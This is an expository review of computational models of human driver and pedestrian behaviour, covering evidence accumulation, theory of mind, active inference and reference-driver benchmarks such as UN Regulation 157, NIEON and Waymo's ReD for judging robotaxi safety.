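Evidence accumulation explains when people act, inverse planning how they read others, and game theory how their choices depend on each other. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, asked how much of this machinery a model needs. They chose five behaviours that earlier studies had observed between drivers and pedestrians:

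- **Short-stopping:** a driver who is giving way brakes harder than necessary and stops well before the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
- **Priority assertion:** a driver who isn't giving way speeds up.
- **Hesitation at a yielding car:** a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is giving way.
- **Hesitation at a gap:** a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that isn't giving way.
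- **Early crossing:** a pedestrian sets off before a yielding car has fully stopped.

They then built up a model from separate psychological theories and ran each version with many parameter settings, up to 100,000 for the most complex versions. This tested whether a version could produce a behaviour at all, which is a fairer comparison than picking one setting for each.

| Version of the model | Behaviours it could not produce |
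|---|---|
| Looks half a second ahead | Short-stopping, priority assertion, hesitation at a gap |
| Adds theory of mind | Short-stopping, priority assertion |
| Adds theory of mind and looks further ahead | Hesitation at a gap |
| Also adds noisy eyesight | None |

In the simplest version, a simulated driver or pedestrian predicts the situation half a second ahead and weighs progress against effort, collision risk and the priority rules. This was enough to produce early crossing and hesitation at a yielding car.

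Theory of mind is the capacity to infer what others believe, want and intend, but in this model it covers only whether the other road user intends to pass first or second. Each road user estimates this from how the other is moving, what would be in the other's interest, or both. Some versions of the model with this ability produced hesitation at gaps, but none produced short-stopping, even when the driver considered how their own braking would affect the pedestrian.

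The reason was the half-second horizon. The model values an action *a* by averaging over the other person's possible behaviours *b*:

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × V(a, b)

As a made-up example, suppose a driver is giving way to a pedestrian. If the pedestrian crosses promptly, the outcome is worth 0.6 to the driver after minimum braking and 0.5 after harder braking, which takes longer. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the outcome is worth −0.2 either way. A driver who looks far enough ahead can tell that harder braking makes crossing more attractive and so raises the chance of a prompt crossing from 40% to 90%. Minimum braking is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and harder braking is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.43. But to a driver who looks only half a second ahead, the pedestrian's prospects look the same in both cases. This driver puts the chance of a prompt crossing at 40% either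 way, which makes harder braking worth only 0.08, and so never brakes more than necessary.

Markkula and colleagues had each road user in their model estimate the long-term value of passing first and of passing second, giving more weight to earlier rewards. Combined with theory of mind, these estimates produced short-stopping and a modest form of priority assertion. Braking works as a signal in the model only if the driver can foresee what the pedestrian would gain from it.

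These versions no longer hesitated at gaps, but adding noise to their vision restored the hesitation. A pedestrian may expect a car a second too early as easily as a second too late. Expecting it too early leads to a short wait, but expecting it too late can lead to a collision, so slowing down is better on average. Adding the same kind of randomness directly to the pedestrian's decisions didn't restore the hesitation.

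### Tests on people

The next comparison used 7,200 trials in which 60 people crossed a virtual road between two cars. When the second car gave way, crossing times had two peaks, because some people went early and others waited until the car had almost stopped. Only model versions with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception predicted this pattern. In Bayesian perception, the simulated pedestrian combines each noisy observation of the car with an expectation based on earlier ones.

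For the final test, Markkula and colleagues linked a driving simulator to a virtual-reality room and had 32 pairs of people meet as driver and pedestrian, 1,280 times in total. They varied whether the road had a zebra crossing and how many seconds away the car was when the pedestrian got the signal to step up to the kerb. Both factors affected who went first, and the model predicted those effects well without being fitted to the new data.

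The researchers helped the prediction by leaving out parameter settings with which a simulated driver or pedestrian in these scenarios still hadn't entered the crossing after 20 seconds. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of human behavior, since people rarely wait that long, but a robotaxi running the model could get stuck in the same way. The simulated drivers also asserted their priority less than real drivers do. Markkula and colleagues suggest that real drivers may speed up partly to shorten the pedestrian's wait. Modeling this would require adding something like the social value orientation described earlier.

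### Prediction in recorded traffic

Markkula and colleagues chose their model's mechanisms by hand, and they acknowledge that a quite different set might explain the same behaviour. Their scenarios also involve only two road users on straight, crossing paths. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, including Markkula, tested how well the model predicts whether a driver will take a gap in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023). The original program was too slow to train on most datasets, so they made it about 10,000 times as fast. The faster version still ignored all road users except the two cars in conflict.

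Researchers compared a cognitive model of drivers' decisions with Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts paths, and with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The data covered left turns and a crossroads in driving simulators, and real roundabouts filmed by a drone. At the roundabouts, the cognitive model's average path error was 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++ and 1.33 for logistic regression. However, the cognitive model predicted only whether and when a driver would go. Two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on drivers who went and the other on drivers who waited, then supplied the path, so the lower error is partly due to the network.

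The results for predicting the decision itself were less favourable. On left turns and roundabouts, Trajectron++ was significantly better in two of six comparisons and worse in one.

In another test, Schumann and colleagues examined unfamiliar situations more directly by keeping the most surprising decisions out of the training data, namely the smallest gaps that drivers accepted and the largest they refused. On those decisions, the cognitive model beat logistic regression in 8 of 11 comparisons and never did worse. It never did significantly better than Trajectron++ and did worse in two comparisons. Trajectron++ had an advantage because it received positions in two dimensions, while the cognitive model received only distances along a line. Even so, the results only weakly support the hope that models based on cognitive theory cope better than a good network where data are scarce. Trajectron++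 also dates from 2020, and newer networks may be harder to beat.

Simulating both drivers' reactions added little. On the surprising decisions, a version in which the car with priority kept its speed did better in 22% of comparisons and worse in 7%. That may be because drivers with priority usually keep their speed. A robotaxi also needs to predict what would happen if it didn't keep its speed, and recorded traffic contains few cases for checking such predictions.

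### Combining cognitive models with learning

Recent models are designed to keep the psychological structure while learning more of the details from data or practice. *Akkumula* (Morando, 2025) replaces hand-written accumulation equations with a network of artificial neurons that each add up input and fire at a threshold. The network learns what to treat as evidence, how quickly each neuron's accumulated input decays, and how the neuron's firing changes the brake, throttle and steering.

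Morando trained the network on data from 25 people who turned right on a test track as a remote-controlled e-scooter approached. It reproduced the general course of their braking and steering, including for one driver left out of the training. But it sometimes braked too early or too late, and it smoothed out the drivers' presses and releases of the throttle. One driver is also a very small test, particularly since Morando selected the version of the network that did best on that driver. The inputs included satellite-measured positions on the track, so the network may have learned where people brake on that track. Because the network learns what to use as evidence, it is also harder to interpret than a model whose evidence is, say, the time until a car arrives.

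Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, give a simulated pedestrian human limits and use reinforcement learning to find how it behaves within them. The pedestrian sees at most two approaching cars per lane, judges distances imprecisely, makes a new decision every 0.3 seconds and needs about 0.35 seconds to change its movement. It can stop, walk, run or step back. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a car hits it, with smaller penalties for delay, near misses and running.

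Wang and colleagues report that a simulated pedestrian trained in CARLA reproduced ten behaviours known from studies of people, on roads with several lanes and many cars. It hesitated more in dense traffic, accepted shorter gaps after a long wait, and sometimes turned back halfway, although nobody had programmed in a minimum safe gap. For most of the ten behaviours, the evidence shows only that the effect goes in the same direction as in people. Crossing times didn't match human ones exactly, which the researchers attribute partly to differences between the simulator and the original experiments.

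This model removes several of the restrictions on Markkula's, but its list of limits and its points are still chosen by hand. It also has no theory of mind, since the pedestrian estimates how cars are moving but not what their drivers intend. That may matter less for pedestrians than for drivers. In Markkula's study, the pedestrian behaviours could arise without theory of mind, whereas short-stopping depended on the driver's estimate of how the pedestrian would respond.

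Developers can also leave a learned model unchanged and use the cognitive research to decide what to test. Markkula and colleagues point out that training a network to minimise its distance from recorded paths doesn't guarantee human-like interaction. For example, stopping a little short of a crossing barely changes a car's average path error but may persuade the pedestrian to go.

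## Active inference as a model of driving

The models in the previous section mostly combine separate mechanisms that researchers chose by hand. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed mainly by Karl Friston, is an attempt to derive behaviour from the single principle that an agent acts to minimise expected surprise, both by reaching preferred outcomes and by reducing uncertainty. A driving model based on this theory uses the same scale to evaluate slowing down for a possible pedestrian and moving over to get a better view.

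Active inference treats preferences as expectations, which gives "surprise" a technical meaning. A driver expects to stay on the road and not to crash. If P(o) is the probability of an outcome o under these expectations, the surprise is −ln P(o). A collision is therefore very surprising to a driver who strongly prefers to avoid one, even on a road where collisions are common.

### A score with two parts

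A driver can't know in advance how a plan π will turn out, so the theory scores each plan by its expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − (H[o | π] − E[H(o | s)])

The driver chooses the plan with the lowest score. E[ln P(o)] is the pragmatic value, which measures how close the expected outcomes are to the preferred ones. The part in round brackets is the epistemic value, the information the driver expects to gain about the state of the world, s. The entropy H[o | π] is high when a plan could lead to many different observations, and subtracting E[H(o | s)] removes the variety that comes only from unreliable observation, for example in the dark.

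*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) applied this score to a driver approaching a parked vehicle that may hide a pedestrian. In a simplified version, a parked van hides part of a crossing, the speed limit is 10 m/s, and the driver thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is about to step out. A conflict with a pedestrian scores −100, driving at 8 m/s scores −2, and leaving the middle of the lane scores −0.3. A clear view of the crossing would settle whether anyone is there, which is worth −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.5.

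| Plan | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 10 m/s | −20 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Slow to 8 m/s in the middle of the lane | −2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Slow to 8 m/s and move left | −2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The table assumes that 8 m/s is slow enough to stop in time, and that the slower car gets a clear view within the planning period only if it moves left. Under those assumptions, the driver slows down and moves left. If darkness made the view correct only 80% of the time, the view would be worth 0.13, and staying in the middle would be the better plan.

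In the simulation by Engström and colleagues, the driver looked four seconds ahead and started with the same 20% belief, although no pedestrian was there. When the car could only drive straight, it slowed down, then sped up once the view opened after about three seconds. When it could also move sideways, it moved left and the view opened about a second sooner. With the belief set to 0%, the driver passed the parked vehicle at close to the speed limit and didn't move over. Engström and colleagues compare this driver to a novice who hasn't yet learned where pedestrians appear. This also limits what the theory can do for unfamiliar situations, because an agent looks for a hazard only if it already considers that hazard possible.

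The same model reproduced some effects of texting while driving. The simulated driver's uncertainty about the car's position in the lane grows while it looks away, until a glance at the road is worth more than continuing to type. Like people in earlier studies, the simulated driver slowed down and drifted more within the lane. It also looked away for shorter periods when the lane was narrower.

The planner by Sadigh and colleagues that inched into a junction also rewarded information, but its designers had to choose a weight, λ, for progress. Expected free energy has no such weight, but designers must still choose the strength of the preferences, which has the same effect. In the van example, raising the penalty for leaving the middle of the lane from 0.3 to 0.6 would keep the driver there.

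### A simulated driver in an emergency

The model by Engström and colleagues would react to a sudden danger much faster than a person does. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) adds human limits to that model. Its simulated driver perceives, predicts and chooses five times a second.

The driver has to infer the distance and speed of a car ahead from the angle the car takes up in the field of view and from how fast that angle grows, which is called looming. For a car of width w at distance x, with the gap closing at speed v, the angle grows at about wv/x². The driver can't detect growth slower than 0.00215 radians per second. If a car 1.72 metres wide is 25 metres ahead, the driver notices the gap closing once v reaches 0.8 m/s. At 50 metres, v has to reach 3.1 m/s. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² takes about half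 a second to create a 3.1 m/s difference in speed, so some of a driver's delay comes from the limits of eyesight.

To predict what the other vehicle will do, the model keeps 75 slightly different estimates of its position and movement. It projects each estimate up to six seconds ahead, with random changes in acceleration and steering. Some of these futures include a collision even in harmless traffic, which would make the driver far too cautious, so the model favours futures in which other drivers follow the rules. In an earlier version of the work, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues tested this bias with an oncoming car that stayed in its lane. The simulated driver braked, moved aside or did both without the bias, but held its course in all but one of 20 runs with it.

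The driver then checks its current plan against the predictions. At each step, the model calculates how far the plan's pragmatic value falls short of the best possible value, multiplies the shortfall by a constant and adds the result to a running total. When the total reaches 1, the driver discards the plan. This is the evidence accumulation described in the previous section, with surprise as the evidence. If a collision were certain and added 0.25 at each step, the driver would discard the plan after 0.8 seconds. If only half the predicted futures ended in that collision, the driver would take about 1.6 seconds.

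To find a new plan, the model generates 100 random sequences of acceleration and steering and scores them by expected free energy. It keeps the best ten, generates 100 more that resemble them, and does this for ten rounds. The search covers about 1,000 plans and can miss the best one. The scores favor plans that keep up speed, stay in the lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. The penalty is 1,000 for driving in the opposite lane, 10,000 for a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s, and 15,000 for leaving the road. The modeled driver needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot from one pedal to the other.

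In one run, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to switch pedals, so the following car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

### Why trust in the rules falls

A driver who always expected others to follow the rules would be helpless against one who didn't. The model avoids this through the way it weights each predicted future:

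weight = min(n_now, harmonic mean of n_next and n_later)

Here n measures how well the other vehicle complies with the rules at the start of the prediction, one step ahead and four seconds ahead. The earlier version of the model set n to 1 for an oncoming car in its own lane and 0.02 for one that had crossed into the driver's lane. With those values, the formula gives:

| Where the oncoming car is now | Where it is four seconds later | Weight |
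|---|---|---|
| Its own lane | Its own lane | 1 |
| Its own lane | The driver's lane | 0.04 |
| The driver's lane | Its own lane | 0.02 |
| The driver's lane | The driver's lane | 0.02 |

While the oncoming car is in its own lane, the model weights a future in which the car stays there about 25 times as heavily as one in which it crosses. Once the car has crossed, both futures get the same weight, because a future's weight cannot exceed that of the car's present behaviour. The driver then no longer assumes that the car will go back, and predicts its path only from how it is moving.

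The driver in Waymo's wrong-way simulation would need this kind of adjustment. But trust falls only after the violation becomes visible, and until then expecting lawful behaviour delays the response.

### Three tests against human drivers

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in the first two of these situations, then used the same parameter values in the third:

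| Situation | Simulated runs | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 896 (28 conditions, 32 runs each) | A meta-analysis of braking times and two sets of road recordings |
| An oncoming car enters the lane | 64 for each of three paths | 21 or 22 drivers per path in a simulator in Leeds |
| A car turns right without yielding | 96 for each of two variants | 26 drivers per variant in a simulator in Guelph, Canada |

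When the car ahead braked, the simulated driver responded later when the initial gap was longer, which closely matched the trend in the meta-analysis. It also braked harder in more urgent situations, as the drivers in the road recordings did. It tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones, but there was too little human data to check that pattern in detail. It crashed only when the gap was half a second, which is shorter than any gap in the human data.

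In the second test, the oncoming car took a steep, medium or shallow path into the driver's lane. On the steep path it crossed in front of the driver, and most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. On the shallow path it came only partly into the lane, and people typically steered towards the shoulder. On the medium path it headed straight for the driver, and most people crashed. The simulated driver behaved similarly on all three paths, crashing in 82.3% of runs on the medium one.

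Limited planning was part of the reason. When the researchers let the driver consider ten times as many plans, the collision rate on the medium path fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. The remaining crashes seem to have happened because the driver was uncertain where the oncoming car would go and expected it to return to its own lane. In another version, without random variation in its predictions, the driver swerved left early and never crashed, but only because the oncoming car kept to its path. If the oncoming driver had steered back into the correct lane, the swerve could have caused a collision.

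A faster response didn't always help either. Without evidence accumulation, the driver braked almost at once but crashed in most runs on the shallow path. The car had stopped completely before it was clear which way to steer, so it could no longer swerve.

The model was less accurate at predicting when people steered. People began steering earlier as the path became shallower, but the model showed no such trend. On the shallow path, it typically began steering at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many people on the steep path braked first and steered only at the end, and that the simulated driver relied more on steering, but they haven't established the cause.

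The third test is the strongest evidence for the model, because the researchers didn't refit it. The driver had a green light, and another car turned right on red into the driver's lane. In one variant the other car had been waiting at the stop line, and in the second it kept moving at a constant speed. Each of the 52 participants faced several of these situations, but the researchers used only each person's first response, since people soon began to expect the danger.

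Both the people and the simulated driver avoided most collisions with the car that had been waiting but often hit the one that kept moving. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the people's. It hit the moving car slightly less often than people did, perhaps because about a tenth of the people who faced that car crashed without any visible reaction. They may have been distracted, and the model doesn't represent distraction. Its response times also varied less than people's, as one would expect when comparing one simulated driver with 26 people.

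When the simulated driver did not expect others to follow the rules, it reacted sooner in this situation and avoided the collision in nearly every run. But that version of the driver was too cautious in the harmless encounter with an oncoming car, so a driver who trusts others enough to make normal progress will sometimes react too late.

### Two cars at a junction

In all three tests, the other vehicle followed a fixed path whatever the simulated driver did. In the two-car model from the first section of this report, two simulated drivers respond to each other. Each approaches a junction at 10 m/s, one starting 65 metres away and the other between 65 and 90 metres away. Schumann and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each starting distance.

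When the drivers could rely only on each other's movement, a lead of five metres, or half a second, was enough for the closer car always to go first. The driver behind braked, and the leading driver detected this and no longer predicted a collision. When neither car was closer, both drivers braked. If one happened to brake a little harder, the other went first. If they braked equally, both stopped and each kept predicting that the other might pull out.

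The researchers then added stop signs with a first-come, first-served rule, a way to signal, or both:

| What the drivers could rely on | Deadlocks from equal distances |
|---|---|
| Movement only | About 48% |
| Movement and priority rules | 20% |
| Movement and signals | 0% |
| Movement, priority rules and signals | 0% |

With 50 runs per row, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, but the difference between movement alone and signalling is much too large to be due to chance.

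Priority rules reduced deadlocks because they let a driver act on a smaller lead. They failed when the two drivers disagreed about who was ahead. Each driver made a final decision about who had priority after stopping at the sign. In one run, each judged the other to be ahead at that moment, so both waited. The rules also created deadlocks that had not occurred when drivers relied on movement alone, because a car well behind could brake late and hard and complete its stop at about the same time as the leader.

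In the model, drivers can signal to ask whether the other driver will yield, or to reply that they will yield themselves. Asking takes effort, so a driver does it only when the expected information is worth more than that effort. The information is worth most when the other driver seems 50% likely to yield. A driver who receives a yielding signal gives little weight to futures in which the other car goes first. The signal could take any form, such as a hand gesture, and the other driver can perceive it from any distance. A robotaxi would have to find a signal that people notice and understand.

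The researchers didn't compare the two-car model with human data. They also acknowledge that it is unrealistic in letting only signals change a driver's estimate of whether the other intends to yield. A driver may therefore ask about the other's intention even when the other car is far behind and will obviously arrive second.

### When a signal or a rule misleads

The expectations that prevent deadlocks can also cause collisions. Schumann and colleagues programmed one car to keep a constant speed while signalling that it would yield. The other car was simulated normally and had a lead of zero to ten metres.

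Most collisions happened when the lead was between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres. With a larger lead, the simulated driver got through before the other car arrived. With a smaller one, the danger was apparent early enough for the driver to stop believing the signal and brake. In between, the driver believed the signal for too long. In a run with a lead of four metres, it accelerated slightly after 4.4 seconds because it expected the other car to slow down. The other car would have had to brake harder and harder to slow down as signalled, and the driver gradually lost trust in the signal. By the time the driver braked, at 5.8 seconds, it could only make the impact less severe.

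Breaking a priority rule has a similar effect. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulated a driver on a priority road who had a small lead over a car that should have given way but didn't slow down. The driver began to doubt the other car after about three seconds. In one run the driver gave up priority and braked at 5.0 seconds, which prevented a collision, but in another the driver braked at 5.2 seconds and crashed. This study has no human data either, so the times illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict how often real drivers would crash.

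A robotaxi's unintended signal could mislead other road users as much as a false one. A driver who thought that the creeping car in Yang and colleagues' experiment was offering to yield would be relying on a signal that the car's software was not designed to send.

### How much the results support the theory

The collision-avoidance model's good fit in its first two tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers set 13 of its 26 main parameters by hand to make its behaviour resemble people's. They tried only three or four values for most of these, and small changes to most of them made little difference. The two that mattered a great deal were the penalty for a collision and the constant that sets how fast surprise accumulates. A moderate change in that constant could shift response times by seconds.

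The third test largely avoids this problem, but it wasn't completely new to the model. Schumann and colleagues wrote the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation, such as staying in lane for the oncoming car and giving way for the right turn. A robotaxi meets situations that nobody has labelled in advance, so a driver model for all of them would need general rules and a way to tell which apply. The researchers think this is feasible using map data but chose not to do it, partly to save computing time.

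The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. Scoring 1,000 plans over 30 time steps with 75 guesses takes more than two million predicted states each time the driver replans. Priority rules add to this because they require new forecasts for every plan. A busy street, with many more than two road users, would require still more computation. A trained network is much faster because it doesn't have to search. But ADAPT, a path-prediction network from 2023, didn't reproduce human behaviour well in the oncoming-car test.

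A more basic objection to active inference is that it can fit anything. Researchers have used it to describe single cells, plants, people and whole cultures, which Schumann and colleagues count as a strength. Critics can reply that a theory compatible with every behaviour doesn't predict any particular one. For example, someone who sees a driver swerve can always find preferences and beliefs under which swerving had the lowest expected free energy.

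This objection applies more to the general theory than to the driving model, which makes definite predictions and mispredicted steering times. The researchers also removed the model's mechanisms one at a time, and none of the reduced versions matched people as well across all three situations. But most of those mechanisms don't come from active inference. Looming, evidence accumulation and the time needed to switch pedals are older ideas from research on perception and driving, and the researchers added them because the basic theory didn't produce realistic reactions.

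The most distinctive part of expected free energy is the value it gives to information, and removing that part from the model changed almost nothing except braking times behind another car. Schumann and colleagues accept that the rest is close to model predictive control under uncertainty, a standard engineering method. They argue that information matters more when a driver can act to get it, as at the parked van. That is reasonable, but the model has been compared with people in the least detail in those situations. The tests are therefore good evidence for a particular combination of human limits, but only weak evidence that drivers minimise expected free energy.

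Four of the collision-avoidance paper's seven authors worked at Waymo, as did three of the two-car paper's six. Waymo also paid Delft University of Technology for part of the lead author's research, and patent applications may cover some of the techniques. Waymo (2026) explains that it uses the model to judge how well its own cars avoid crashes. This gives the company a direct interest in the result, because its cars can more easily outperform the simulated human if that human crashes more often.

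The human data don't remove this concern entirely, because two of the paper's Waymo authors also worked on the Leeds experiment. The Canadian experiment dates from 2020 and came from a separate group, which is another reason to give the third test more weight. The code and simulation data are public, so outside researchers can run further tests, but the code's licence allows only non-commercial use.

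## Comparing the vehicle with a model of a careful human driver

A collision doesn't by itself show that a self-driving system drove badly. If another car swerves across the road half a second before impact, a good driver may hit it too. A reference driver, a computer model of a careful and competent human, helps testers separate such cases from those in which the system should have done better.

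The tester usually starts with a conflict that another road user causes, such as a car running a red light, and recreates it in simulation with the self-driving system in place of the driver who has to respond. The tester then repeats the conflict with the reference driver in the same position and compares the outcomes. An injury model converts the speed and direction of any impact into a probability of serious injury, so a system scores better if it hits the other car more slowly. If only the system crashes, a careful person would have avoided the crash. If both crash, the conflict may have been beyond human ability, or the reference driver may be a poor model of a careful human.

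### The competent driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. Its first version, which the legal research service Lexploria reproduces, applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. For situations without a specific rule, it required the system to limit the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

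An annex gives numerical values for this driver. When another car cuts in, the driver starts to perceive a risk once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Perceiving the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and braking begins 0.75 seconds later. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car ahead in the next lane, travelling at 40 km/h, starts to cut in. In the automated car's place, the model driver would lose this much of the gap:

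| Stage | Duration | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap was more than 10 metres when the driver began to perceive the risk, the model avoids the collision, and the automated car should too. If the gap was 8 metres, the model hits the other car while going about 18 km/h faster than it. That collision would count in the test as unavoidable for a human, but the automated car should still reduce its severity.

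Anyone can repeat this calculation, which is an advantage in a legal standard. But the model either does nothing or brakes fully, so it doesn't represent a defensive driver who eases off when a neighbouring car begins to drift.

The annex now describes two driver models, and researchers have tested both in simulations of 38 near-crashes from a study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the events. The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because the human driver, by definition, avoided a crash in every near-crash. Even so, crashing in events where ordinary drivers didn't makes that model a doubtful standard of competence.

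### NIEON and the moment of surprise

The regulation's model always takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. Real drivers' response times vary with the situation, and in a conflict that develops gradually it isn't obvious when to start measuring them. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, measure from the moment events first contradict what the driver expected.

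Waymo built this idea into NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. For each type of conflict, its researchers define what a driver would initially expect, such as that the car ahead will keep its speed, and what the driver has to realise instead. They then mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts:

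response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

In a made-up example with an intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.8, a driver responds after 0.9 seconds if the car ahead brakes so hard that the danger is clear after half a second. If a car creeps out of a side road and its driver's intention takes 2.5 seconds to become clear, the response comes after 2.5 seconds. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), traditional methods tend to predict responses that are too late in sudden conflicts and too early in gradual ones.

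Once NIEON responds, its braking builds up to 8.3 m/s² in under 0.3 seconds. The tester also simulates braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and excludes swerves that leave the road or hit a fixed object.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied NIEON to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Waymo first released the results in 2022, so they apply to much older software than its cars use now.

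The researchers put Waymo's system in place of 39 drivers who had to respond to someone else's action. In 20 cases, it avoided the crash without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, which neither Waymo's system nor NIEON could have prevented. The other 16 cases required hard braking or steering. Waymo's system avoided 12 of those collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Waymo's system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

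A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because the system's estimated risk was lower in all six cases where NIEON crashed. All six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, and in three of them NIEON hadn't started to brake or steer before the impact. The system did better mainly because it responded sooner.

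NIEON took over only after Waymo's system had entered the conflict, and it started at the system's speed. This isolates the emergency response, but the comparison doesn't show how a careful person would have approached the junction. In one case, NIEON's estimated injury risk was higher than in the original crash. The human driver in that crash had been going slightly below the speed limit, while Waymo's system, and therefore NIEON, was driving at the limit.

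Waymo also used NIEON in deciding whether to start driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated conflicts in 35 groups. To pass, the system could have no more collisions than NIEON in any group, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars couldn't make up for bad results with cyclists. The system passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't report by how much.

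### What ReD adds

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which uses the active inference model from the previous section as a benchmark. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company also expects ReD to help explain how people would behave in the crash scenarios its robotaxis encounter.

NIEON predicts when a driver responds, and the tester counts the best outcome from three manoeuvres. A real driver has to choose a manoeuvre without knowing which one will work. ReD makes that choice itself and can revise it as the situation develops. This matters in head-on conflicts, where *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes people as waiting before they respond, depending on the time left, their uncertainty and the available escape routes. The paper therefore warns against applying general reaction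 times to such conflicts.

A more realistic driver model can make the test easier for the vehicle to pass. In the earlier test with an oncoming car heading straight for the driver, the published model usually crashed, although an early swerve to the left would have avoided the collision. A tester who counted the best of several manoeuvres might therefore have classed the collision as avoidable, but it looks excusable when the vehicle is compared with a realistic driver.

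According to Waymo, ReD can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict entirely. NIEON can't do this because it takes the tested car's approach to the conflict as given. A tester could therefore use ReD to assess whether a robotaxi should have slowed earlier beside a row of parked vans, though the model's early caution is less well tested than its emergency responses.

Finally, ReD calculates surprise automatically, so nobody has to mark where it begins and ends in every scenario. Waymo says this could allow tests on thousands of scenarios. The company had already run NIEON on more than 13,000, so the change mainly reduces human work. The model's heavy computation is less of a problem here than it would be in a car, because a test doesn't have to run in real time. Waymo doesn't explain in its announcement how ReD obtains the traffic rules that Schumann and colleagues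 wrote by hand for each situation.

### Which human should be the standard

A model that accurately reproduces ordinary drivers will also reproduce their crashes. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that a less skilled or less experienced driver doesn't qualify as a reference, because a system could match that driver and still be unsafe. In the head-on test, for example, a robotaxi could crash in four out of five runs and still do slightly better than the active inference model.

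That might be acceptable if no human could reliably escape. But the simulated driver crashed much less often when Schumann and colleagues let it consider more plans. Data on ordinary drivers can show which version resembles them more closely, but not how much planning ability society should expect of a careful driver or of a machine that replaces one.

NIEON is the clearest example of how Waymo gets from a model of ordinary drivers to a model of a careful one. Waymo fits the response times to drivers who had their eyes on the road, and assumes that the modeled driver is never distracted, sleepy or drunk. It can then change the intercept of the response-time model, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower group of attentive drivers. Waymo holds its system to a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, because a collision is more likely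 to severely injure a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues explain this policy but don't give the intercepts.

In the earlier cut-in example, replacing the regulation's braking with NIEON's stronger braking would reduce the gap needed by about one metre, as would responding 0.18 seconds sooner. A small change in the intercept can therefore cause a collision to be judged a failure when it would otherwise have been excusable.

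Waymo calls ReD careful and competent but doesn't say in its announcement how ReD's settings differ from those of the published model, which the researchers tuned to ordinary participants. Waymo could make ReD more careful by raising the penalty for a collision, making surprise accumulate faster or letting it consider more plans. The earlier results show that these changes don't always help, since a driver who brakes too soon may lose the chance to steer away.

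Another approach starts with what drivers should do. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) derives ten characteristics from regulations and highway codes, including anticipation, patience and communication, and proposes measuring them against data from optimal driving. This avoids treating common bad habits as acceptable, but someone still has to decide which driving is optimal.

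Comparing the vehicle with the average driver is easier because crash statistics already exist, but those statistics include drunk, tired and distracted people. A system could therefore beat the average and still crash where an attentive person wouldn't. A tester could instead require the best response that the sensors, brakes and tyres physically allow. Scanlon and colleagues place NIEON between the average human response and this limit. There is a good case for requiring more than NIEON where the technology allows it, since a car that can watch every direction at once can reasonably be expected to respond late less often than a person.

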